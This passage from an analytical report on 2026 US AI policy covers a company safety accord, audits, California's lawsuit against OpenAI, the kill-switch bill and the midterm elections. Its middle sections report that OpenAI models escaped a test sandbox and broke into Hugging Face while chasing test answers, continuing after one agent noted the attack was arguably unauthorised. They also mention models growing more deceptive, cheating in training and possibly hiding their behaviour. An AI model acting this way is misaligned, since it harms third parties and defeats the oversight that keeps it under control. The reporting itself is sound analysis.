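On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and xAI's founder Elon Musk signed an accord with President Trump on the safety of frontier models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the four layers of control the companies agreed to. Each company would monitor what its models can do and whether the models behave as intended, in training and in use. An internal team would check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor would check it again. An independent committee of the board would receive the reports and make sure problems get fixed.

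On paper, the accord goes further than SB 53, which requires neither an outside audit nor a board committee. However, NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord has no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. An auditor that is paid by the company and sets its own standards could approve almost anything. INPO's inspectors, by contrast, worked for an organisation jointly supported by all the utilities and judged every plant against common standards. The AI companies did agree to meet regularly to set standards, so they could still build something similar.

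The accord also lacks the Seoul promise to stop if a model is too dangerous. That omission may explain why it attracted such a wide range of signatories, as the one-sentence statement on extinction did in 2023. The Associated Press reported that Amodei wanted a slowdown, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had played down concerns about runaway AI.

The accord could be an early step towards a law on audits. According to its text, it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If the companies commission serious audits and publish the results, legislators who want to require audits will not have to wait for an auditing industry to develop. California's SB 53 might also give the accord some force, because a large developer that falsely claimed to have passed an audit of its catastrophic risks would arguably break the law's ban on misleading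 statements about how it manages them.

The accord could also crowd out regulation, and it closely resembles the arrangement that Malhotra and colleagues found most effective at doing so. Its commitments are modest, and most of the leading American developers joined. The companies were already doing some of these things or had promised them before, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). On the day of the signing, Trump also pledged that the government would not limit AI's development. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that he called the accord "morally binding" and expected the companies to police each other. Utilities did police each other through INPO, but they had a common inspector and a regulator that could close their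 plants.

There is little sign so far that the accord has satisfied the public. In October, after the accord, Navigator Research found more demand for regulation than it had the previous December. But AI systems had broken into several companies' networks in the meantime, which could have raised demand even if the accord lowered it. Many voters have also probably never heard of the accord.

A survey experiment could separate these effects fairly cheaply. Researchers would describe the accord to a random half of participants, then ask everyone whether audits should be compulsory. If support is around 65 percent, they would need about 1,500 people in each half to have a good chance of detecting a five-point drop. They should also survey legislators' staff, since a member of Congress who doesn't want to vote on AI can now say that the companies are already dealing with it.

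State officials have kept regulating AI. The day after the accord, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a bill that stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Earlier in September, he had approved independent child safety audits for companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). This is only weak evidence that the accord isn't crowding out legislation, because the legislature had passed its bills by the end of August, before the accord. Amodei's proposal for a federal law, two months after he signed the accord, is better evidence because it indicates that at least one signatory doesn't regard the accord as a substitute for legislation.

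### Whether company practice holds under pressure

A law modelled on company practice is only as good as that practice, and a company's safety rules matter most when they are expensive to follow. On September 28, the day before the accord, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

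This is good evidence that internal tests can stop a valuable product. But OpenAI had unusually strong reasons to look careful that week. Its president was about to visit the White House, and California's attorney general was investigating the company over its models' July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks after shelving the earlier model. Outsiders can't easily judge whether it would have made the same decision in a quieter month, or with no successor nearly ready. SB 53 gives them little help, because it requires transparency reports only on models a developer deploys.

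Outside reviewers can reveal more. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misaligned behaviour was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

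Anthropic deserves some credit for letting a critic see unpublished material and publish an unflattering verdict. A company with no safety culture probably wouldn't do that. But a safety case that relies on a model's limited capabilities gets weaker as models improve, and METR cannot make Anthropic address this. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could have ordered changes if it had reached a similar conclusion about a reactor.

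METR's review also shows a problem with laws that rely on published documents. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, as long as they explain why and keep the full version for five years. Removing these details is reasonable, because a detailed account of weak monitoring would help anyone trying to evade it. But people who read only the published version may be too reassured. An auditor with full access would partly solve this, which is a good argument for restoring the duty California left out.

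California is trying to hold a company to its safety promises through older laws. In November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that its AI agents had escaped. Bonta blamed "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). That is almost the opposite of the safety culture the nuclear experts defined.

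OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the safeguards it had strengthened and the reports it had published since the attack (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The objection to being singled out is a weak defence of the company but a fairly strong argument for rules that cover the whole industry.

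The state is asking for court-ordered changes, any profits from the alleged misconduct and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). At that rate, 400 violations would equal one maximum penalty under SB 53, so the court-ordered changes and the profits probably matter more. No court has ruled on the claims.

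If California wins, companies will have to take their public safety promises more seriously even where no AI law requires them. They might also respond by promising less, since a company that says nothing about its testing can't mislead anyone about it. A legal duty to publish makes this harder, because under SB 53 OpenAI can weaken its framework but must still have one.

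## Do accidents create support that campaigns cannot?

An accident can put a danger on politicians' agenda within days, which campaigns rarely manage. But attention usually fades quickly, and the law that follows has usually been drafted beforehand. Campaigners therefore argue that they must find allies and write proposals before anything goes wrong. The first serious test of this argument in AI came in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into another company's computers during an evaluation. Members of Congress responded almost immediately. But voters were about as likely as a year earlier to believe that AI could get out of control, and the bill most closely linked to the incident was still in committee in late November.

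### Policy windows and focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon based his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* on 247 interviews with people involved in US federal health and transport policy. He described three largely independent processes. Officials come to see a condition as a problem, specialists develop proposals, and elections and shifts in the national mood change what is politically possible. A policy window opens when the three coincide.

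Kingdon found that specialists often work on a proposal for years before anyone in power wants it. Many have a favourite solution and wait for a problem to attach it to. Opportunities to pass a proposal end quickly, because officials may decide that they have dealt with the problem, or fail to agree and move on. A group that starts drafting after an accident will probably finish too late.

Thomas Birkland studied accidents in *After Disaster* (1997), where he defined a focusing event as sudden, fairly rare and either harmful or a sign of greater harm to come. It affects a particular place or group, and the public learns of it at almost the same time as policymakers, so officials and industry have little chance to manage the news first.

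Birkland compared how Congress responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Scientists and engineers had organised around earthquakes and used each one to argue for better preparation. Hurricanes had no comparable group, so Congress mostly discussed relief. The damage a disaster does is therefore a poor predictor of how much it will change policy.

An accident can help pass a proposal that already exists, as the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill did. In March 1989 the tanker ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Congress had by then argued for about 14 years over who should pay for oil spills, partly because members disagreed about overriding stricter state laws. It passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months after the spill and left the state laws in place.

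Kingdon doubted that an accident could create support by itself. He thought it also had to confirm an existing worry, lead people to discover a wider problem or happen close to similar events. The July 2026 incident did all three.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

That month OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the tests in a closed environment and turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products so that it could measure the models' full abilities. The models got out of that environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI (2026) concluded that the models were looking for the answers to the test.

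The harm was limited. Hugging Face said the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but it found no sign of changes to its public models, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026).

OpenAI was slow to notice that its models were targeting Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they began around July 10, but the company's monitoring did not raise the alarm until July 19. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents getting forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise how much this mattered.

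Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI said on July 21 that its own models were responsible. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) appeared the next day, and much of the later coverage took its tone from that headline. On July 23 Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. A White House official said President Trump's technology adviser had been briefed, according to the news report *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident* (Congressman Ted Lieu).

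The pressure grew as other companies reported similar cases. Anthropic checked its own records and found three (Digital Spirits, *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, 2026). On August 3 the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI's Sam Altman for a briefing, and fifteen Republican state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. Meta disclosed another case on August 6. On August 26 OpenAI published a full report and called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

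The best-known senators' letters came later still. On September 10 Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation into OpenAI, and Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies information about its models (ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026)). At the end of July, before most of this, Branch (2026) had complained in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* that Congress had not done much. Congress might have continued to do little if the other companies had found nothing.

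### Why this incident and not earlier ones

AI systems had already been used in more harmful attacks. Digital Spirits describes how someone used Claude and ChatGPT between December 2025 and February 2026 to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. American politicians paid little attention. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its model to automate most of an espionage campaign. The report made the front pages, but in Washington it led to little more than a congressional hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing.

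Digital Spirits suggests that the July incident drew attention partly because the companies stressed its importance. In April, by contrast, Anthropic disclosed deep in a 244-page document that a model had escaped a test environment. Presentation probably helped, but it can't fully explain the difference, since Anthropic also publicised the Chinese campaign.

Another difference is that no person had directed the July attack on Hugging Face, whereas politicians could blame the earlier campaign on China and the Mexican thefts on a criminal. Unlike the April escape, the July attack also had a named victim who could complain. These differences made it a much clearer example of the danger that campaigners had been describing.

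### A bill that was already written

The kill-switch bill fits Kingdon's account closely. Virtualization & Cloud Review notes that the posted draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in and eight days before OpenAI admitted its part. The incident therefore can't have inspired the bill, though it may have hurried its introduction and certainly got it more attention. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a broader bill introduced the same day, also came from an earlier draft, which its sponsors released on June 4.

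Lieu was ready too. He had signed a statement on extinction risk before ControlAI's campaign began, and he had a bill to offer within two days of OpenAI's disclosure. His readiness is the best evidence in the episode for reaching legislators early, but he has a degree in computer science and may have needed less persuading than most of his colleagues.

The bill would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earn their operator at least $500 million a year. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that companies would have to be able to restrict such a system, reduce its computing power or shut it down. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so after certain incidents, such as an AI sabotaging a shutdown instruction or causing at least 10 deaths. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of $20 million a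 day.

The bill might not have applied to the incident that made it famous. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to outside users and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was for internal research, and the break-in began during a test. A lawyer could argue that the attack was no longer part of the test once it reached another company, but the sponsors would do better to rewrite the clause than rely on this argument.

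A shutdown power would not have helped much in July either. OpenAI could already stop its models and began doing so when it noticed the problem, but it took nine days to notice. Proposals prepared in advance can pass quickly, but they may have been designed for a different kind of accident.

### Did attention rise without belief?

Fear of losing control of AI was about as common in the October Reuters poll as in August 2025, and it has hardly changed since 2023. The simpler explanation is that people who already had this fear felt the incident confirmed it, and most others were not persuaded, although fear could have fallen before the incident and recovered after it.

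General opinion of AI may have worsened slightly. In September, 39 percent of adults said AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 percent in August (The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If August's sample was about as large, chance alone could explain the rise, since it could produce a difference of up to 4 points.

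Attention is harder to measure, since no pollster seems to have asked the same people how much AI mattered to them before and after July 21. Politicians and journalists plainly gave AI more attention. It is less clear that the public did, since most participants in Engagious' focus groups that summer had not heard of the incident. In September, 69 percent of adults said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, but that was a separate news story from the incident.

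The incident increased attention to AI risk much more clearly in Washington than among voters. It could do this without changing anyone's beliefs. A legislator who already thought AI somewhat dangerous had a reason to send a letter that week and could expect reporters to write about it.

A pollster could still check the effect on voters. Any firm that was interviewing people about national priorities between about July 18 and July 25 could compare those who answered before OpenAI's announcement with those who answered after it. The two groups should otherwise be fairly similar, and events in August and September would not affect the comparison.

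### What else was happening

Much of the political activity had other causes. In June the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models after learning that one model's safeguards could be bypassed. Anthropic could not check users' nationality and had to suspend access for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). So Washington was already fighting over who could switch off an AI model when OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face. Midterm elections were also approaching, and data centres and jobs were campaign issues.

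The events of September are even harder to interpret. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced he was leaving Anthropic because the companies cared more about beating competitors than about safety. Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. Several rivals agreed, and Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" (WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026)).

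Hawley and Van Hollen wrote their letters two days after Coxon's announcement, and both cited the break-in at Hugging Face. But *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) repeats a report by Semafor that a resignation at Anthropic was the main motive for a bipartisan Senate bill. John Thune, then the majority leader, was one of the senators working on that bill. If the report is right, one employee's warning may have influenced a more powerful politician than the break-in did.

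The two events may also have worked together. Other researchers, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, had quit AI companies with similar warnings, but they hadn't gotten a Senate leader to work on a bill. Senators could connect Coxon's warning to something that had just happened. Kingdon would expect this, but one summer isn't enough to show how much either event would have achieved alone.

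### Klonick's objection: hype leads to the wrong fix

The law professor Kate Klonick accepts that regulation is coming but worries that the incident will produce the wrong kind. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) argues that OpenAI described a failure of its own controls as proof of how capable its models were, so its apology also worked as an advertisement. Klonick uses the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about its products.

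Klonick thinks a kill switch addresses the problem as OpenAI framed it, a machine too powerful to contain. She sees the problem as a company that lowered its safeguards, set up its containment badly and exposed another firm to harm, with no outside oversight. She proposes mandatory incident reports, independent audits of testing, security standards for internal experiments and liability for harm to others. She also warns that a poor rule is hard to replace. For example, websites still show cookie notices, although hardly anyone thinks they protect privacy well.

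OpenAI's August report supports much of this. It describes warning signs that staff saw in May but did not connect to the later trouble, which is more a management failure than an engineering feat. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, adds that the company had no legal duty to disclose the incident, because the California and New York laws set such a high threshold for harm.

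But Klonick wrote before Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own cases. Carelessness at one developer does not fully explain similar failures at several, although all of them could be careless. OpenAI also found that its model had become more inclined to cheat in complex ways during training. Better containment would make such a model less dangerous to others without making it more trustworthy.

Her remedies also appeal to people who fear extinction. Incident reports and audits would help whether the main problem is reckless companies or uncontrollable machines, so supporters of both views could back the same bill. The kill-switch bill would already require companies to report incidents within 15 days. The choice between her agenda and Lieu's is less stark than she suggests, provided Congress extends that requirement to tests.

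### Did the models "go rogue"?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to the word "rogue". In a post quoted by Common Dreams, she argued that it stops people from distinguishing autonomy from a badly specified reward on an assigned task. In this case, OpenAI had told the models to find and exploit weaknesses. The security specialist Dan Guido, whom Klonick quotes, called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off".

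Others think "rogue" is accurate enough. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the testing group Palisade Research, told AFP that the models understood that OpenAI did not want them to hack another company and did it anyway (Khaleej Times' *Has AI become too powerful?* (2026)). OpenAI's report partly supports this. One agent noted in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised, but the agents continued.

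Both sides agree that the models were trying to get a better test score, not to harm anyone. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) compares them to genies, which grant a wish in a way the person never wanted. This seems a better description than "rogue" because it covers both the assigned goal and the forbidden means. It is still alarming, because a system that will break into other people's computers to finish a task could cause a disaster without rebelling.

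Calling the AI "rogue" in headlines got the incident noticed, but it also made a correction likely. The technology critic Karl Bode observed that coverage became calmer within about a week, as reporters had time to examine what had happened (Bode, in *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired*). A lawmaker who repeated the first version may then feel misled and be less willing to take a campaigner's next call.

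### Hasty law

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has a more basic objection to legislating after an accident. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch' Act Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he doubts that the government could use a shutdown order quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. He expects companies to meet the official standard and then stop competing on safety. He also thinks that officials could abuse the power and that the rule would burden American developers but not Chinese ones.

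The article calls the bill a "knee-jerk reaction" to a single incident, but the draft's date contradicts this. Thierer's concern about abuse is stronger, but the government had already used export controls in June to force Anthropic's newest models offline, without any kill-switch law. Lieu's bill would require orders to be proportionate and let companies appeal, so it could limit a power that officials are already using more crudely.

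A proposal prepared before an accident can still be a bad one. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the September 11 attacks in 2001, and several of its surveillance powers came from proposals that members had earlier declined to adopt. An accident helps whoever has a draft ready, including agencies that want more power and companies that want weaker rules. Legislators can partly guard against this by making new powers expire unless they renew them, as Congress did with some of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers.

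Congress has so far shown little sign of hurrying on AI. Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that legislation could not be rushed, and the House soon left for the election campaign. Lieu wants his bill passed before the session ends in early January, which would still be more than five months after he introduced it. The toughest legal response so far has been California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which relies on laws that were in force long before the incident.

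### Waiting for the right size of accident

A strategy that depends on accidents works only if an accident is large enough to frighten politicians but small enough to recover from. The Hugging Face break-in met both conditions by luck. Booth notes that the same behaviour in a hospital or a power grid could have done much more damage. Having a bill ready will be no use if the first failure politicians take seriously is catastrophic.

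Small accidents can also lead people to underestimate a danger. In experiments published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people who knew about near misses often made riskier choices than people who did not, apparently because a narrow escape made the danger seem smaller. A politician could look at several AI break-ins that did little lasting damage and conclude that companies can handle them.

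Useful accidents may also become rarer. Ladish expects models to get better at hiding their behaviour, much as Holden Karnofsky feared in 2023. A company that notices a failure may not tell anyone. OpenAI disclosed its part in July after the victim had already gone public and contacted the police, so that disclosure is weak evidence that it would report an intrusion nobody else had seen. Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, asked for far more detail about the incident so that others could learn from it (Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*).

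If a law required companies to report failures during internal tests, lawmakers would rely less on luck and would see a pattern of small problems before a large one. Attention would also be spread over years instead of a few weeks after a frightening headline. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's AI safety law, says the version the legislature passed would have forced OpenAI to disclose the July break-in, but that lobbying weakened it before the governor signed it.

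## What did the 2026 US elections show about AI as a voting issue?

In the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, more than half of American voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their vote, though far more said so about prices and corruption. In local votes across ten states, people almost always chose to restrict data centres. But opponents of data centres mostly complain about water, noise and electricity bills, so these votes are weak evidence of support for rules on frontier models.

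### What the exit polls asked

Exit polls question people as they leave polling places and reach early voters by telephone and online. The research firm SSRS ran the 2026 exit polls for news organisations including the major television networks and the Associated Press, according to The Standard's *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections*. Of the voters polled, 23 percent called AI and data centres "crucial" to their vote and another 33 percent called them a major factor. About 90 percent gave one of those two answers for the cost of living, and about as many did for government corruption. According to Boston 25 News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026), more than half called corruption crucial. That is over twice the share for AI.

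Voters rated these issues separately, so they could call all of them crucial. The pollsters also asked them to choose the country's single most important issue. *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026), Adevărul's Romanian report on NBC's results, lists the six options. The economy got 39 percent, the state of democracy 33 percent and immigration 14 percent, followed by health care, foreign policy and crime. AI was not an option, so the share of voters who would have picked it is unknown, but it is probably no higher than the 23 percent who called AI and data centres crucial.

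Voters still named AI more often than congressional staff expected. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey of senior congressional staff, only 6 percent named AI or data centres among the three issues they thought would matter most to voters, while 93 percent named inflation and the cost of living. The comparison is loose because staff could name only three issues, while voters could name any number.

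A bigger problem is that the exit poll combined AI and data centres in one question, so a voter angry about an electricity bill and a voter afraid of human extinction from AI would have given the same answer.

News reports also disagree about how many voters think AI will harm society more than it helps. NDTV Profit cites NBC's figure of two thirds, while CNN's was 57 percent. Both networks belong to the group that shares the SSRS poll, so a difference in the voters surveyed probably doesn't explain the gap. Later updates to the results are also unlikely to explain it, because CNN's early figures for the most important issue and for President Trump's approval, reported in The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026), are all within a point of NBC's later ones.

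The networks may instead have used different wording or treated undecided voters differently. For example, if 14 percent of voters said AI would do neither and NBC left them out, CNN's 57 percent would become about two thirds (57 ÷ 86 ≈ 0.66), but this is only a guess about the questionnaire. The lower figure is safer to quote, and it matches the 57 percent of adults who called AI bad for society in October's ABC News poll.

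### Local votes on data centres

Voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local measures, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The 40 include votes against proposals to promote development, according to UA.News' *US voters back data center restrictions in 40 votes*, so the many reports that voters approved 40 restrictions are slightly wrong. The exception was Harwood, a North Dakota town of fewer than a thousand people, which rejected extra reviews for large industrial projects. Other trackers count as many as 46 measures but show the same lopsided result.

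Most of the measures were narrower than the headlines suggested. Many applied only to facilities above a power threshold, typically 25 megawatts, or paused construction for a limited period, such as 180 days. One Kansas measure imposed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). But the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard banned data centres outright, with 76 and 77 percent in favour (Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*).

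The industry campaigned in these elections. Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election* (2026) reports that Build American AI, a nonprofit with ties to Leading the Future, spent more than $5 million on advertisements in Ohio, Wisconsin and Kansas that praised data centres for creating jobs. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) cites an estimate by Data Center Resistance that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1 nationwide. Data Center Resistance is not a neutral source, but the results would be striking even if the industry's advantage were much smaller.

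Opposition to data centres seems to have held up much better during a campaign than support for gun background checks did in Nevada and Maine. Across all the measures, 77 percent of voters rejected data centre development, according to Capital B. An October poll by Ohio Northern University found that 55 percent of Ohio adults opposed data centres in their communities (Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026)).

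The gap doesn't mean that the advertisements backfired. Citizens started more than half of the measures, so the votes mostly took place where opposition was already strong. A statewide vote would be a harder test.

### Opposing a building and supporting safety rules

In August 2026, survey researchers asked 1,000 American adults to explain their views on data centres in their own words. They report in The Conversation (2026) that 65 percent opposed having data centres built in their communities. Twenty-eight percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent the cost of utilities. Only 13 percent expressed distrust of AI or the industry.

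Even so, attitudes to AI and to data centres go together. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed a local data centre, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. People who dislike AI may be quicker to believe that a data centre will drain the local reservoir, and a noisy construction site may also turn people against AI.

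Limits on data centers do little of what a safety law would do. A 25-megawatt cap, for example, doesn't require anyone to test a model or report an incident. Local limits have also barely slowed construction so far. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments, with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts. Developers expect to bring 38 gigawatts into service by 2027. The National Law Review adds that limits on new sites may raise rents at existing ones, so some established owners could profit.

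The votes are more useful to safety campaigners as evidence that people who dislike part of the AI industry can organise and win. Politicians have noticed. Trump spent months praising data centres, yet a group that Popular Information's *Trump praises data centers* calls an alter ego of his own super PAC sent out a leaflet attacking a North Carolina Democrat for being "open to large AI data centers". (A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.)

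Campaigners could try to turn this opposition into support for safety rules. The AI Policy Institute's June survey suggests that some opponents might accept a data centre in return for rules on the AI it runs, though people whose wells are running dry probably would not.

### Two networks with AI money

Two networks of super PACs and nonprofits spent heavily on the elections with opposite aims. One of them, Leading the Future, wants light federal regulation that would override state AI laws. It had raised about $125.8 million by late October. Truthdig attributes $125 million of that to five donors: the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, their firm gave $50 million, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. Leading the Future was modeled on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the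 2024 elections to help its friends and punish its critics.

Public First wants stricter AI rules and is led by two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart. Scripps News (2026) reported that its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. The nonprofit doesn't have to name its donors (Texas Tribune, 2026), and the public knows about Anthropic's first $20 million because the company announced it. Both networks therefore rely on money from people who profit from AI, so a contest between them is a poor substitute for one between the industry and the public.

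NDTV Profit, which carried Bloomberg's report on the results, gives the totals.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Winners | 41, with two races uncalled | 10 |
| Share who won | 85 percent | 59 percent |

These win rates are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Suppose that 40 of its 48 candidates each had a 95 percent chance of winning without its help, and the other eight each had a 45 percent chance. Even if the network's money made no difference, about 42 would win on average (40 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.45 = 41.6).

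The chances in that example are invented, but the actual spending fits the pattern. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes The Intercept's analysis of official records up to late October. By then, the two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries, where parties choose their candidates, and only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

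Leading the Future mostly lost when it did take risks. Its biggest late bet was on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that a super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the race, but Graham lost. Public First lost races partly because Republicans had a bad year. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that Public First did better with Democrats than with Republicans, several of whom lost.

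Money spent in a safe seat can still make a difference, because the primary usually decides who will hold it. Primary voters can't choose by party label and often know little about the candidates, so advertising may matter more. For example, Representative Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, narrowly won her North Carolina primary after a Public First super PAC spent more than $1.6 million to help her. But spending doesn't reliably win primaries. Brown (2026), in *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois's Democratic primaries*, found that the AI and crypto industries lost most of the Illinois races they entered in March.

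Winning candidates may also disappoint their backers. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then came out in favour of state AI regulation. Public First also ran advertisements for him, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026), so both networks could count his win as a success. How the winners vote on AI bills will be a much better measure of what the money achieved than their election wins.

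### Why did Alex Bores lose?

The networks' most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary for a US House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety law, lost to Micah Lasher by 39 percent to 35. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million to help him.

Industry critics can read this as a successful punishment. Before the vote, Bores warned that the spending would deter other lawmakers from regulating AI (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). The spending can deter them even if it didn't decide the race, as long as they think it did.

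The result seems less bad for safety campaigners than it first looks. They seem to have spent almost twice as much as their opponents, but Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* reports that Michael Bloomberg, the billionaire former mayor, also put at least $10 million behind Lasher. That brings the outside money on Lasher's side to about $18 million, compared with the roughly $19 million that Transformer counts from all the pro-safety groups supporting Bores. Lasher also had the endorsements of the state's governor and of the retiring congressman, his former boss. With the money about even, it is not very surprising that an establishment favourite beat a challenger by four points.

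Some observers think the attacks helped Bores by making him famous. *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) made this argument soon after Leading the Future targeted him. On the prediction market Kalshi, Bores's chance of winning rose from 10 percent in November 2025 to 31 percent on the eve of the vote, but Lasher's also rose, from 61 to 68 percent. Both men gained as traders gave up on the other candidates, so the attacks explain at most part of Bores's rise.

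The victory also cost Leading the Future donations. Brockman abandoned a planned second donation of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. Nor did the group gain an ally in Lasher, who had campaigned for a national moratorium on building data centres and promised in his victory speech not to take his cues from either side's AI companies.

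None of these readings shows much about what voters thought of AI safety. Leading the Future's ads attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data analysis company, so a voter could have turned against him while agreeing with his law. He nearly won by campaigning mainly on AI regulation, which suggests that the subject doesn't ruin a candidate in a wealthy, heavily Democratic district. It is still unclear whether it wins votes there or anywhere else.

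### AI and the swing to the Democrats

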